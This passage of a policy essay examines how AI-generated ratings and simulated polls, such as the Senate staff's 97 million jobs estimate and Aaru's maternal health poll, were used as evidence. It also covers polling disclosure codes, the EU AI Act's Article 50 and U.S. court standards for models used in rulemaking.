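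The staff make a bigger assumption when they convert affected tasks into lost jobs. They estimate that 76% of bookkeeping jobs will disappear. If software did three-quarters of a bookkeeper's tasks, an employer might keep a quarter of its bookkeepers, or keep them all and take on more clients, or move them to work that clients used to do without. The OpenAI research behind the staff's ratings measured how far language models could affect tasks, but did not determine whether that would help workers or replace them.

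Pethokoukis (2025) made this objection in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, the day after publication. He also asked ChatGPT whether the method was sound and got a harshly critical answer, but that answer is no better as evidence than the original ratings.

Several other critics came from organisations that favour automation. Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, objected that the model leaves out firms' costs of adopting new tools. He noted that a small change of method once cut estimates of AI job losses from 47% to 9%. He also compared the 100 million lost jobs with the 480 to 720 million times that Americans would leave a job over a decade anyway. That comparison is weak, because most of those people leave one job for another, while the staff were counting jobs that would no longer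 exist.

ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, objected in *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025) that the staff had simply treated less complex tasks as easier to automate. The staff describe no such rule, so this criticism does not apply.

The report also drew criticism from the other side. Muldowney (2025), in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, supported several of the senator's proposals, including the 32-hour week, but objected that the staff had used ChatGPT in place of real data and hadn't talked to workers who faced displacement. The task lists and employment counts were real data, but the ratings used to make projections from them were not.

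The staff had anticipated some of this criticism. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that their analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". They called the result one potential future in which companies push hard for automation. They don't seem to have published a reply to the critics.

The estimate lost its caveats as it was repeated. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) kept "could" and mentioned ChatGPT in the text, but its headline presented the estimate as a finding. On 25 February 2026, Sanders told the Senate that a "well-researched report" had found that nearly 100 million jobs could be lost, including those of 47% of truck drivers. The speech, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), doesn't mention ChatGPT, so a senator who hadn't seen the original report would have had no reason to ask how the figure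 was produced.

Sanders announced a bill in the speech to halt the building of AI data centres. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, omits the 97 million figure. Its findings rely instead on quotations from technology executives and scientists, several of which are predictions about jobs that nobody has tested either.

AI systems have improved a great deal since GPT-4.1 rated these tasks, so some of its ratings may seem less exaggerated now than they did in 2025, but the inference from tasks to jobs is still flawed.

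### The Tony Blair Institute's 20%

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a British think tank founded by the former prime minister, had used much the same approach the year before in a paper on what AI could do for public services, published on 9 July 2024. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, reported its main results, which were that AI could save about 20% of the public-sector workforce's time, worth £10 billion a year by the end of the new parliament. Dunton's article puts the job losses at 1.15 million over two parliaments, while ITPro's *Tony Blair thinks AI is a silver bullet for public sector efficiency* puts them at around 1.5 million over 20 years.

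Card describes the method in *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, quoting the paper. The institute's researchers also used O*NET, which lists about 20,000 tasks. They wrote that asking experts to judge each one "would make our analysis intractable", so they asked GPT-4. It first sorted each task by several features that affect whether AI can do it. The researchers then gave it each task again with its first answers. At the end, it picked a type of AI tool for the task, estimated the time saved and judged whether the tool would be worth its cost. By these estimates, AI would save little time for ambulance staff and probation officers, and a lot for administrative staff and secretaries.

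Dividing the question into stages probably makes the answers more orderly, but it doesn't add information, because the same model answers every stage. A mistake in the first stage also carries through to the last. In addition, the institute was estimating savings in British occupations, but O*NET catalogues American ones.

The press soon noticed that GPT-4 had done the rating. 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research* quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who compared the method to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The comparison is unfair, because the results for ambulance crews and secretaries suggest that GPT-4's ratings were at least not random. *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study* reports the journalist Aaron Bastani's point that the institute's largest donor is Larry Ellison of Oracle, a company that would probably profit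 if governments bought more computing.

Card's deeper criticism, which also applies to human experts, is that many tasks have no clear answer when taken out of context. For example, one O*NET task is to compile and analyse data on site conditions such as drainage for environmental reports. AI is probably already used in that work, and better tools would change the task as much as take it over, so it is hard to know what "done by AI" would mean. He credits the institute for admitting that it used GPT-4, but says that its paper lacks the detail needed to repeat the work.

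According to *The Tony Blair Institute did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results* (2024), a spokesperson for the institute replied within days that the press had oversimplified the research and that the research had built on academic papers and empirical work. The description above supports the first claim, but neither claim explains how the institute knew that GPT-4's estimates of time savings were about right.

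Blair presented the findings at a conference the same week and argued for automation on BBC radio. The institute later published papers about the Department for Work and Pensions and about local government. *The challenges and opportunities of local government and AI* (Whittaker) notes that the first of these again estimated the time that AI could save. A year later, the Alan Turing Institute and its partners used a survey of how British public servants spend their time to estimate that generative AI could support 41% of that time, as *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* (Werner, 2025) reports. This does not confirm Blair's claim that AI could partly automate more than 40% of tasks, because the 41% is a share of working hours, not of tasks. Neither figure is the 20% of time saved that the £10 billion depends on.

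The method has since been used closer to actual decisions. Lima (2025) describes a project for a Brazilian ministry in which Anthropic's Claude extracted the duties of public-service jobs and GPT-4 Turbo assessed how far automation might affect them. The ministry wants these analyses to inform choices about creating, merging or abolishing hundreds of careers, and about future entrance exams. In the FDA's terms, a wrong answer there has much larger consequences than one for a press release.

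### What a committee can check now

Nobody can score a ten-year projection before the vote, but its parts are open to inspection.

The ratings are the easiest to test. Having people rate all 20,000 tasks may be intractable, but a random sample of 300 is manageable. If three people who do each job rate every sampled task, at five minutes per rating, the work takes 75 hours. Their answers can then be compared with the model's, but some agreement will happen by chance. If the model calls 70% of tasks automatable and the workers call 50% automatable, they would agree on half of the tasks by chance, so 75% agreement is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The three workers' agreement with one another is a useful ceiling, because a model can hardly match people who disagree with each other, as they may well do on tasks like Card's drainage report.

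The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. Random errors mostly cancel out over 15,638 tasks, but a 20-point bias toward "automatable" carries over into the estimated number of jobs. The committee can measure the bias on the 300 tasks and subtract it, as the city did with its poll of 400. The corrected figure would still reflect what workers expect, and they could be wrong about the next ten years too.

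With even less effort, committee staff can run the same ratings again with the same prompt, then with the grades reworded, then with another company's model, and publish the range. They should recompute the total under at least two rules for turning scores into jobs, since identical ratings gave losses of 20,000 or 53,000 jobs for the invented occupation above, depending on the rule. Asking about five years as well as ten gives a consistency check, because AI that can do a task by 2030 can also do it by 2035. If a newer model raises the total from 97 million to 120 million, the increase may reflect real progress in AI, but it also shows members how much the headline figure depends on when the ratings were run.

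Past cases are the most valuable evidence and the hardest to get. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. ITIF notes that between 2013 and 2021, the number of insurance underwriters, among the most endangered in their ranking, grew by 16.4%, while the number of recreational therapists, ranked safest, fell by 8.9%. Two occupations picked by a critic aren't enough to judge the ranking, and Frey and Osborne set no firm date. A fair test would check whether, across the whole ranking, high-risk occupations shrank more than their earlier trends implied.

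Committee staff could test a current model on the 2013 task list in the same way. The model has probably read about what has happened to those occupations since, so a good result would prove little, though a poor one would count heavily against the method.

A cleaner test is to ask forecasters for shorter-term predictions too. The Senate staff's figures imply that there were about 3 million customer service representatives in 2023 and that 2.46 million of those jobs will be lost over the decade, or about 246,000 a year at an even pace. The staff didn't claim that the pace would be even, and losses could come late. But they could say now how many such jobs they expect in 2027 and 2028, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish the counts. Those counts can also test the ranking. If the method has any skill, employment in the occupations that GPT-4.1 rated most exposed should start to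 fall behind employment in the others, relative to earlier trends, well before 2035.

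## Disclosing how the figure was made

The Senate staff disclosed that ChatGPT had rated the tasks behind their figure of 97 million jobs, but the figure was later cited on the Senate floor without that disclosure. Simulated polls can lose their disclosures even more easily, because a result such as "78.8% support more funding", which comes from a real case, reads the same whether or not a pollster asked anyone.

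### The maternal health poll

On 19 March 2026, Heartland Forward, a non-profit policy group in Arkansas, launched a campaign to halve the US maternal mortality rate within five years. It had commissioned Aaru, a simulation start-up, to estimate public opinion. Heartland Forward's summary, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), reports that 78.8% of Americans support more federal funding, 79.2% support paid maternity leave from employers, and 75.7% support expanding Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to cover care after birth. Nearly 60% of "respondents" report that they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth.

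The method note, at the very end, explains that Aaru simulates "thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data", but omits the question wording, dates, language model and any measure of error. It also claims that Aaru's approach, unlike polling, avoids bias, respondent fatigue and interviewer effects. Simulated people don't get tired, but Silver Bulletin calls the suggestion that the method escapes bias "frankly preposterous".

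Heartland Forward's press release, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), disclosed the simulation in a method note from the first day. But the note describes a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults", with "targeted oversamples" in nine Southern states. In a real poll, an oversample means extra interviews with a group, which make that group's results more precise. Here it could only mean extra draws from the same model. A reader who knew polling well might have read the whole note and still believed that Aaru had interviewed people.

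Some of the release's claims had no published figures behind them. It describes a "bipartisan groundswell" and support "across political lines", but neither document gives a result by party. The release defines its fifteen groups by geography, race, gender, insurance and education, while the summary calls them all "geographies". The release also shortens the postpartum proposal to "Medicaid expansion" in one place, which Americans usually take to mean opening the programme to more low-income adults, a much more contested policy.

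The 78.8% could have been a reasonable prediction of opinion if Heartland Forward had called it a prediction and reported how accurate Aaru's earlier predictions were. No simulation could support the sentence about complications, because "Respondents report" means that people described what had happened to them, and nobody did. The press release makes a broader claim, "Nearly 60% of Americans report". That figure would be doubtful even as a prediction of what people would say, since Verasight's synthetic respondents were off by 30 points on experiences of inadequate medical care.

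Two other findings rest on the same invented reports. One is that more than 86% of people with this experience support policy action. The other is that rural communities are "more directly affected", because 67.7% of rural respondents had personal or second-hand experience of complications, over 11 percentage points more than elsewhere. A rural hospital could cite the second finding to argue for keeping its maternity ward open. The argument might be right, but it would need evidence from medical records or a survey of rural women.

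Axios covered the launch the same day. Its story presented Aaru's "new findings" that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, but did not mention that the people were simulated. After critics pointed this out, Axios added the words "an AI simulation research firm" and an editor's note. The corrected story, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), still reports that the findings "show" what a majority of people trust. The majorities were only 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses, so an error of 3 points could have removed them.

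The correction did not cover the other figures, which appeared in a second story. On 31 March, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) reported that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue and that more than two-thirds support "Medicaid expansion". It attributed the figures to Heartland Forward and did not mention Aaru or a simulation. Readers who found this story first had no reason to look for the editor's note on the other one.

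In May, the campaign announced a partnership with the US health department, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, which also disclosed that Heartland Forward had sponsored an Axios event. The announcement does not tie the partnership to the simulated figures. But by then the campaign was close enough to government that an official might easily have received them.

### A survey of real voters in July

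The campaign later paid for a real survey. KAConsulting, the firm of former Trump adviser Kellyanne Conway, surveyed 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 16 July, with a margin of error of 3 points, according to Axios' *Poll*. At least 80% of voters supported 13 of the 15 policy proposals. Readers could easily take this as confirmation of the March figures, especially because some of the numbers are similar.

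| | March simulation | July survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Simulated adults | 1,001 registered voters |
| Care after birth | 75.7% support expanding Medicaid coverage for it | 83% support a full year of coverage |
| "60%" | Nearly 60% "report" complications, their own or those of someone close | Around 60% worry about having a healthy pregnancy and getting care |
| "88%" | See maternal mortality as a serious problem | Support telehealth and specialty care for high-risk pregnancies |

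One of the two 60% figures measures a past event and the other a worry, which Femtech Insider's *Poll finds broad bipartisan support for maternal healthcare* describes. The two 88% figures match by coincidence.

The question on care after birth is the closest to a repeated one, but its 7-point gap can't be read as Aaru's error. One figure covers all adults and the other covers registered voters. Some people who like "coverage" may also dislike "Medicaid". The pollsters also read voters a short set of facts about maternal deaths, after which the share who said maternal health needs to improve rose from 77% to 86%. The news reports don't make clear whether voters heard those facts before or after the policy questions. If they heard them before, the 83% describes a better-informed public than the one Aaru set out to simulate.

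Closer agreement would not have proved much either. When nearly every proposal gets over 80%, someone who guessed 82% each time would do well without knowing anything about maternal health. A fair test would have needed questions that divided the public.

Heartland Forward was already paying for 1,001 interviews, so for little extra money it could have run a much better test by asking four or five of Aaru's questions, word for word, before presenting the facts. Outsiders can't do this now because the March documents don't include the questions' wording.

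Real polls need to be published in full too. Motherly's *Maternal deaths are mostly preventable* reports that the facts moved Democrats fastest, from 65% to 78%, while Axios gives larger jumps for Republican women (21 points) and Trump voters (17). Only the full tables could show which is right. Motherly also describes the July poll as the first time Olivia Walton, the campaign's founder, could put a number on the common ground. It is unclear whether the campaign had stopped relying on the March numbers or the writer hadn't heard of them.

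### Median Strategies, which had no method at all

In August 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies published polls of the Democratic primary for governor in Wisconsin, the governor's race in Nevada and the mayoral race in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles poll put Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead, and her campaign posted it as evidence that she was "gaining momentum". On 17 August, the firm admitted that it had faked the results in what it called a "short-term social experiment". The campaign deleted its post.

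One firm's Wisconsin poll had the candidate Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, who won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America*. The person behind the firm turned out to be a 21-year-old recent graduate.

Some online accounts that collect polls shared the numbers, but the major aggregators kept them out. According to *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026), the New York Times noticed that the firm had not disclosed who ran it or given basic information about its methods. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne read the Wisconsin method statement and found that it named neither the source of the voter list nor the vendor that had supplied part of the sample. Both organisations wrote to the firm, got no answer, and left the polls out.

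These editors treated missing information as a reason to exclude a figure. That put the burden of proof on the firm, so the editors didn't have to show that the polls were fake. A legislative clerk can do the same with two emails, one to the group that sent the figure and one to the company that produced it.

Radcliffe admits that the method has a limit, since Median could have invented plausible answers. An earlier firm, Research 2000, did something like this. According to *Reading the 2026 Polls* (Traugott, 2026), it prepared full press releases with a methodology section and a sample questionnaire without interviewing anyone. Disclosure rules work on people who are careless or leave things out, but a determined liar can fill in every box, so the clerk should also ask for the underlying data when a figure matters.

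The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026), the main professional body for American pollsters, condemned the fabrication, writing, "No individuals responded to survey questions." Nobody answered the maternal health poll either, and Weatherby and Recht call Aaru's findings "made up" in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*.

I think the comparison is only half right.

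Aaru's figures came from a procedure that could be rerun and tested, so they may contain some information about opinion, though nobody outside the company can tell how much. Median's numbers contained no information beyond what its author already believed about the races. But neither set of figures supports a claim that people reported something.

### What the professional codes require

AAPOR must have started revising its code of ethics before Heartland Forward's release, because its *Proposed Revision of Code of Professional Ethics Summary* (2026) is dated 23 March, only four days after that release. Members adopted the changes in June.

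AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings. Under the code, synthetic responses and digital twins are not participants, and researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data. These rules apply however accurate the data are.

The code also lists what researchers must disclose when they release results to the public or a client. They must explain how they generated any AI responses, give the number of human responses, and state which tasks AI performed and how people checked its work. If they don't know something on the list, they must say so. Readers should be able to find all this without following a series of links. Organisations in AAPOR's transparency programme have had the same list since July, in *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026).

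The number of human responses is the most useful disclosure for a clerk. Silver Bulletin describes a poll by the Public Sentiment Institute that combined 373 real respondents with 114 AI agents. Reporting a sample of 487 would hide that nearly a quarter of it was simulated. If 50% of the people and 60% of the agents supported a measure, the combined figure would be 52.3%, a majority that didn't exist among the people polled.

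AAPOR's task force on AI explains the reasoning behind the list in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). The task force recommends against reporting the number of AI instances, because that number depends on technical details such as how the software groups and repeats its requests, and reveals little about bias. The "5,000" in the rent cap summary is such a number. For studies that others may want to reproduce, the task force recommends a second tier of disclosures, including the model's name and version, the dates of use, the settings and the main prompts.

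The code requires researchers to explain how they validated the AI's output, but not to publish the result. "We compared our simulation with earlier polls" would apparently satisfy the rule even if the simulation was off by an average of 15 points.

Two older duties in AAPOR's code matter as much as the new ones. Members must tell clients what a public release has to disclose, and they must correct clients' distortions in a forum as similar as possible to the one where they appeared. A member who had produced the maternal health figures would have had to publicly correct the phrase "Nearly 60% of Americans report." But the code binds only members, and AAPOR does not certify anyone's competence.

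The international code for market research goes further in making clients as well as researchers responsible for disclosure. Under ICC/ESOMAR (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association ESOMAR, both are responsible for disclosing whether AI or synthetic data played a significant role in published findings, and how far people oversaw it. Both must also make sure that the results aren't misleading. Heartland Forward couldn't leave these duties to Aaru under the code, although ESOMAR probably couldn't discipline a think tank that never joined.

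Britain's Market Research Society (MRS) covers AI mainly through guidance. *Guidance on Using AI and Related Technologies* (2023) distinguishes what the MRS code requires of members from recommended practice, which it marks with the word "should". The code defines data analytics to include modelling and forecasting, so it probably covers a simulation even if the simulation has no participants. A later advisory paper, *AI and Synthetic Data in Market Research* (2025), warns that synthetic data reflects sudden changes in behaviour poorly.

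In the United States, the Insights Association's *Code in Action* advises researchers not to present synthetic data as equivalent to human responses "without appropriate validation". A seller could therefore argue that a validated simulation may be presented as equivalent. AAPOR's definition rules out that argument, and it is the better rule for a public body, because even a very accurate prediction of an answer is still a prediction.

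### Pollsters and aggregators

Gallup is experimenting with simulated people and has set itself stricter limits than most. Marlar and Ritter promise that Gallup will never present simulated responses as human ones or imply that it measured people directly. They also promise to publish the results of validation tests, including the method's limitations, which fills the gap in AAPOR's code. However, these promises cover only Gallup, which can change them.

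Poll aggregators have the simplest rule because they can leave a figure out. FiftyPlusOne excludes fully synthetic polls and hybrids that mix interviews with simulated responses. Silver Bulletin goes beyond AI and also excludes "polls" produced by MRP, a technique that uses a statistical model to estimate opinion in small areas from a larger survey.

A committee doesn't need to copy these exclusions. An aggregator has to know how much independent information each poll adds to its average, but a committee can read a single figure together with its caveats. A committee could reasonably accept a hybrid with a proper statistical correction, such as the city's poll of 400, even though FiftyPlusOne would reject it.

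### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 is the only one of these rules that carries fines, of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that a later amendment postponed only a few specific duties. Under Article 50(4), organisations that use AI to generate text and publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

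In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission interprets "public interest" broadly and the exception strictly. According to Stephenson Harwood's *European Commission Adopts Guidelines on Article 50 Transparency Obligations* (2026), public interest covers politics, public administration and public health, among other subjects. The exception requires a substantive review and no longer applies if AI materially changes the text after sign-off. Organisations have to label text they publish now even if they generated it before August, but not text they had already published by then.

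Suppose a think tank in Brussels published a simulated poll about maternity care. If its staff wrote the text and took only the percentages from a simulation, Article 50(4) probably wouldn't apply, because it concerns AI-generated text. If a model drafted the text and an editor reviewed it properly, the exception would apply. Either way, this article might allow the think tank to publish "60% of respondents report" without an AI label. Even a label would tell readers only that AI wrote the text, not that nobody answered the questions.

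Article 50(2) separately requires providers of AI systems to mark their output in a way that software can detect. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market before then had to comply only from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). The marks won't help much with statistics, because they are lost when someone types "62%" into a briefing.

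### The rules side by side

| | AAPOR code | ICC/ESOMAR code | Gallup's promises | Article 50(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Members | Members, adopting bodies and, on paper, clients | Gallup | Organisations using AI to generate the text |
| Tell the public about AI | Yes | Yes, if its role was significant | Yes | Yes, unless a person reviewed the text and someone is responsible for it |
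| Avoid "poll" and "survey" | Yes | No specific rule | Avoid any wording that implies people answered | No |
| Explain how the answers were generated | Yes | Source and method, in terms the public can understand | Yes | No |
| Give the number of human responses | Yes | No specific rule | No specific promise | No |
| Describe human checks | Yes, including how | Yes, their extent | Yes | No |
| Publish the measured error | No | No specific rule | Promises validation results | No |
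| Correct a client's distortion | Yes, in a similar forum | Researcher must be consulted before publication | No specific promise | No |

An organisation could comply with Article 50 and still leave out nearly everything the clerk needs. AAPOR's list is the best starting point, and the clerk should add the measured error to it. None of these rules requires a legislature to ask for anything, although agencies that write regulations are often legally required to publish their own methods.

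### A statement short enough to quote

Heartland Forward's disclosure was in the right documents but in the wrong place. Reporters quote a sentence or two, so the disclosure has to be in the same sentence as the number. For the rent cap, with an invented sponsor and invented test results, it could read:

> An AI simulation predicts that 62% of the state's adults support a cap on rent increases. No people answered the question. On 20 earlier housing questions, the simulation was off from real polls by an average of 9 points, usually overstating support. The Tenants' Alliance paid for the simulation.

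This disclosure is about 50 words long. A reporter with room for only the first sentence would still tell readers that the figure is a prediction by an AI simulation. "A synthetic survey of 5,000 respondents found that 62% support a cap" would be easier to misquote, because people shorten phrases by dropping adjectives, which would leave "a survey of 5,000 respondents."

The statement leaves out the sample size and the 1.4-point margin of error because they would make the figure look more reliable than it is. The 9-point miss is more useful to a legislator, who can see from it that a real poll might have found a narrow majority or none.

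The group should attach a longer note for anyone who wants to check the work, containing:

- the model's name and version, and the dates on which the group used it
- the exact question and the persona prompt
- the source of the personas' traits, and any human answers used to build them
- the number of runs, with the highest and lowest results
- the 20 test questions, with the date of each prediction and each real poll.

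When a figure combines real and simulated answers, the result from the real answers should come first. The city could write: "In a poll of 400 residents, 62% supported the driving charge. Adjusting the result with AI predictions gives 63%."

An advocacy group has little reason to volunteer a 9-point error, so the clerk will often have to write the statement and record what is missing. For the maternal health figure, the two public documents are enough:

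> An AI simulation by Aaru predicts that 78.8% of Americans support more federal funding to reduce maternal mortality. No people answered the question. Heartland Forward paid for the simulation and published the figure without a test of the simulation's accuracy.

The clerk should leave out the claim about complications until someone has asked real people.

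## What agencies, courts and legislatures require of a record

Nobody can sue the clerk for leaving that statement out of a briefing, but people harmed by a U.S. federal agency's regulation can usually ask a court to review it. The court reviews the regulation against the administrative record, meaning the documents on which the agency based its decision.

Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes a noise limit for leaf blowers that would cost manufacturers and gardeners $1.2 billion a year. Quiet has no market price, so the EPA needs an estimate of what people would pay for it. It buys a synthetic survey, in which simulated households are willing to pay an average of $40 a year. If 50 million households live within earshot of a leaf blower, the estimated benefit is $2 billion a year. The benefit exceeds the cost only if the true average is above $24. The vendor won't disclose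 its prompts, its population table or which language model it used.

### A model that fits the case

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside regulations that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges check whether the agency considered the important issues and explained how the evidence led to its choice, but they don't redo the agency's science. Many of these cases go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Its main rulings on models long predate language models, but the same reasoning applies to them.

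A lawyer challenging a poor simulation would probably first cite the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Columbia Falls Aluminum Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998). Aluminium smelters line their pots with carbon, and the used linings contain cyanide, arsenic and fluoride. The EPA required companies to treat the linings before burying them, and checked the treatment with a laboratory test that imitates how water washes contaminants out of waste in a town landfill.

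Only one company was treating the linings on a large scale, and it buried the residue separately from other waste. With nothing to dilute it, the residue stayed highly alkaline, which made the contaminants dissolve more easily. The treated waste met the laboratory test's fluoride limit of 48 milligrams per litre, while liquid from the landfill contained 2,228 milligrams per litre. The EPA admitted that its test modelled these conditions poorly but went on requiring it. The court threw out the standard because a model is arbitrary if it "bears no rational relationship to the reality it purports to represent".

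The laboratory test failed because the EPA applied it to conditions it didn't imitate, not because it was a bad test in general. Four years earlier, the same court had rejected a rule because the EPA had used a model of how gases spread through the air for a chemical that was apparently solid at the relevant temperature. In the leaf blower case, a vendor might show that its simulation predicts national opinion of the president to within 2 points. That would be little evidence of what a household would pay for a quiet Saturday, and an opponent could argue that the agency had made the same mistake.

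What the EPA knew also mattered. Opponents of the leaf blower rule can send the agency published comparisons in which simulated people were far off on questions about their own lives. Once those studies are in the record, the agency has to answer them. The court requires a "full analytical defense" of a challenged model, and an answer such as "the vendor is a leader in its field" would not meet that requirement.

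The test still leaves agencies a lot of room. The court wrote in *Columbia Falls* that models need not fit every application perfectly. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 1976 case about lead in petrol, the D.C. Circuit allowed the EPA to act on "inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies". The EPA could therefore cite a synthetic survey beside data on house prices near noisy streets and a small survey of real households, if all three supported the same conclusion. Ten runs of one vendor's simulation would not count as numerous studies, because they would share the same errors.

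### A method that opponents can examine

A simulation that fits its subject well may still fail in court if nobody outside the agency could examine it in time to comment. Before most federal regulations take effect, the agency has to publish a proposal and let the public comment. The D.C. Circuit's *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) established that commenters must also be able to see the important data and methods. When the EPA proposed limits on pollution from cement plants, it published a short account of its test results without identifying the test sites or methods, according to Quimbee's summary of the case. The court objected to rules that rest, to a critical degree, on data "known only to the agency".

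With a secretive vendor, the agency doesn't know the method either.

The D.C. Circuit's *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007) shows how closely judges will examine a model's steps. The agency had raised the daily driving limit for long-haul truckers from 10 hours to 11. To justify the change, it relied on a model of how crash risk rises with fatigue, which it had revised after losing an earlier case.

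In the raw data, fatigue was a factor in 4.4% of fatal truck crashes in the tenth hour of driving and 9.6% in the eleventh, more than double. The data gave a single combined figure of 25% for the thirteenth hour and beyond. The agency fitted a smooth curve to these numbers but placed the 25% at hour 17 instead of hour 13, which made the curve climb more slowly around hour 11. The agency then divided each hour's risk by the average for the first 11 hours. In the finished model, the eleventh hour was only 30% riskier than the tenth.

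The agency committed two violations. It published none of this until it issued the final rule, so nobody could comment on it, and even then it didn't explain why it had chosen hour 17 or that average. At the hearing, the agency's lawyer justified hour 17 by saying that drivers who crashed after more than 12 hours had been driving for about 17 on average. This may have been a good reason, but the court wouldn't consider it, because an agency has to defend a rule with the explanation it gave when it made the rule.

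A synthetic survey has many steps like these. Suppose 5% of the simulated households say they would pay $400 a year, and the other 95% say $21 on average. The overall average is 0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 21, or about $40. If the vendor had capped answers at $100, the average would have been about $25, barely enough to cover the cost of the rule. If it had discarded the $400 answers as unrealistic, the average would have been $21, less than the rule costs. Researchers make such choices in surveys of real people too, but they can publish and defend them. The EPA couldn't explain a choice the vendor never disclosed, and it couldn't bring in the vendor to explain it after someone had sued.

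To win a case over a missing document, opponents have to say which parts of it they object to and show that they could have mounted a credible challenge. An agency doesn't need to take new comments on a figure that only confirms an earlier analysis by the same method. If the EPA had already justified the noise limit with real data and added the simulation afterwards as a check, the vendor's secrecy would probably do little harm. The secrecy is a serious problem when the $2 billion depends on the simulation. The FDA similarly distinguishes between models with high and low influence.

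Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote in 2008 that the duty to disclose had no basis in the text of the Act. He now sits on the Supreme Court, which has not endorsed the doctrine. Even when challengers win, the result may not last. The D.C. Circuit (2013) later described the trucking ruling as resting on "two technical shortcomings", and the agency eventually kept the 11-hour limit with a better explanation. But it had to make that explanation public, so the rule's opponents could dispute it.

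No appeals court appears to have ruled on a synthetic survey, so it is unclear how much an agency would have to explain about the language model itself. Nobody can trace how a model with billions of parameters arrives at "$40". The court has asked agencies to explain "the assumptions and methodology used in preparing the model", which an agency could probably do by publishing the prompts, the settings, every step from raw answers to final figure, and a test against real households. Using a model whose weights anyone can download would help, because an opponent could then rerun the survey with a different cap.

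### Information quality and "Gold Standard Science"

Agencies also have to follow rules about the information they publish, whether or not anyone sues. The Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in a spending bill in 2000, required the White House budget office to write guidelines, and the office issued them in 2002. They cover information that an agency puts out or adopts as its own. If a lobby group sends the EPA a simulated poll, the guidelines apply to the poll if the EPA cites it as a reason for its rule, but not if the EPA only posts it with the other comments.

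The guidelines are stricter for "influential" information, which has a clear and substantial effect on important policies or private decisions. A $2 billion benefit estimate surely qualifies. The agency must be open enough about its data and methods for a qualified outsider to reproduce the result within an acceptable margin. That margin is useful for language models, whose answers vary between runs. But outsiders can't rerun a model that its owner has retired, so the EPA should save every simulated answer as well as the prompts.

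However, the guidelines make an exception for trade secrets. An agency that can't release the method must apply "especially rigorous robustness checks" and document them. The EPA could therefore use the secret survey if it ran checks like those in earlier sections, such as changing the order of the persona's traits, and published the results. If the vendor allows no such checks, the agency can't meet the general rule or the exception.

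Enforcement of the guidelines is weak. Someone who thinks the $40 is wrong can ask the EPA to correct it and appeal to the EPA if it refuses. In 2006, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the Salt Institute, a trade group that disputed government statements about sodium, holding that the Act gives no one a legal right to correct information. The guidelines are most useful as a source of arguments in comments on a proposed rule, which the agency has to respond to.

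The Paperwork Reduction Act may also make synthetic surveys tempting. Under the act, an agency needs the budget office's approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people, and approval often takes months. A survey with no human respondents would seem to fall outside that requirement. It would also fall outside the budget office's standards for statistical surveys, which require agencies to look for bias when fewer than 80% of the people they contact respond. Buying simulated answers would save an agency half a year, but the agency would lose the review that might have caught a badly worded question.

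In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that lists nine qualities federal science should have, including being reproducible, transparent and open about error and uncertainty. The order covers the behavioural and social sciences, so it should apply to a synthetic survey. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, including any source code, and explain how uncertainty carries through their models. For the leaf blower rule, that would mean reporting the $21 to $40 range along with the $40 figure.

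The order requires agencies to publish what they have, and it protects confidential business information. If the vendor never hands over its prompts, the EPA has no prompts to publish. Like most executive orders, it creates no right that an outsider can enforce in court. Many scientists objected to how it is enforced, which puts political appointees in charge of deciding whether an agency's scientists have broken the rules and of correcting their work.

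The order's first test was a report on children's health by the Make America Healthy Again commission, which the White House had published the day before Trump signed the order. The report was clearly influential information. Within a week of the signing, the news site NOTUS found that several of the studies in the report's references did not exist, and other reporters found traces of ChatGPT in some of the links. The White House called these formatting problems and replaced the references.

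### Britain and the European Commission

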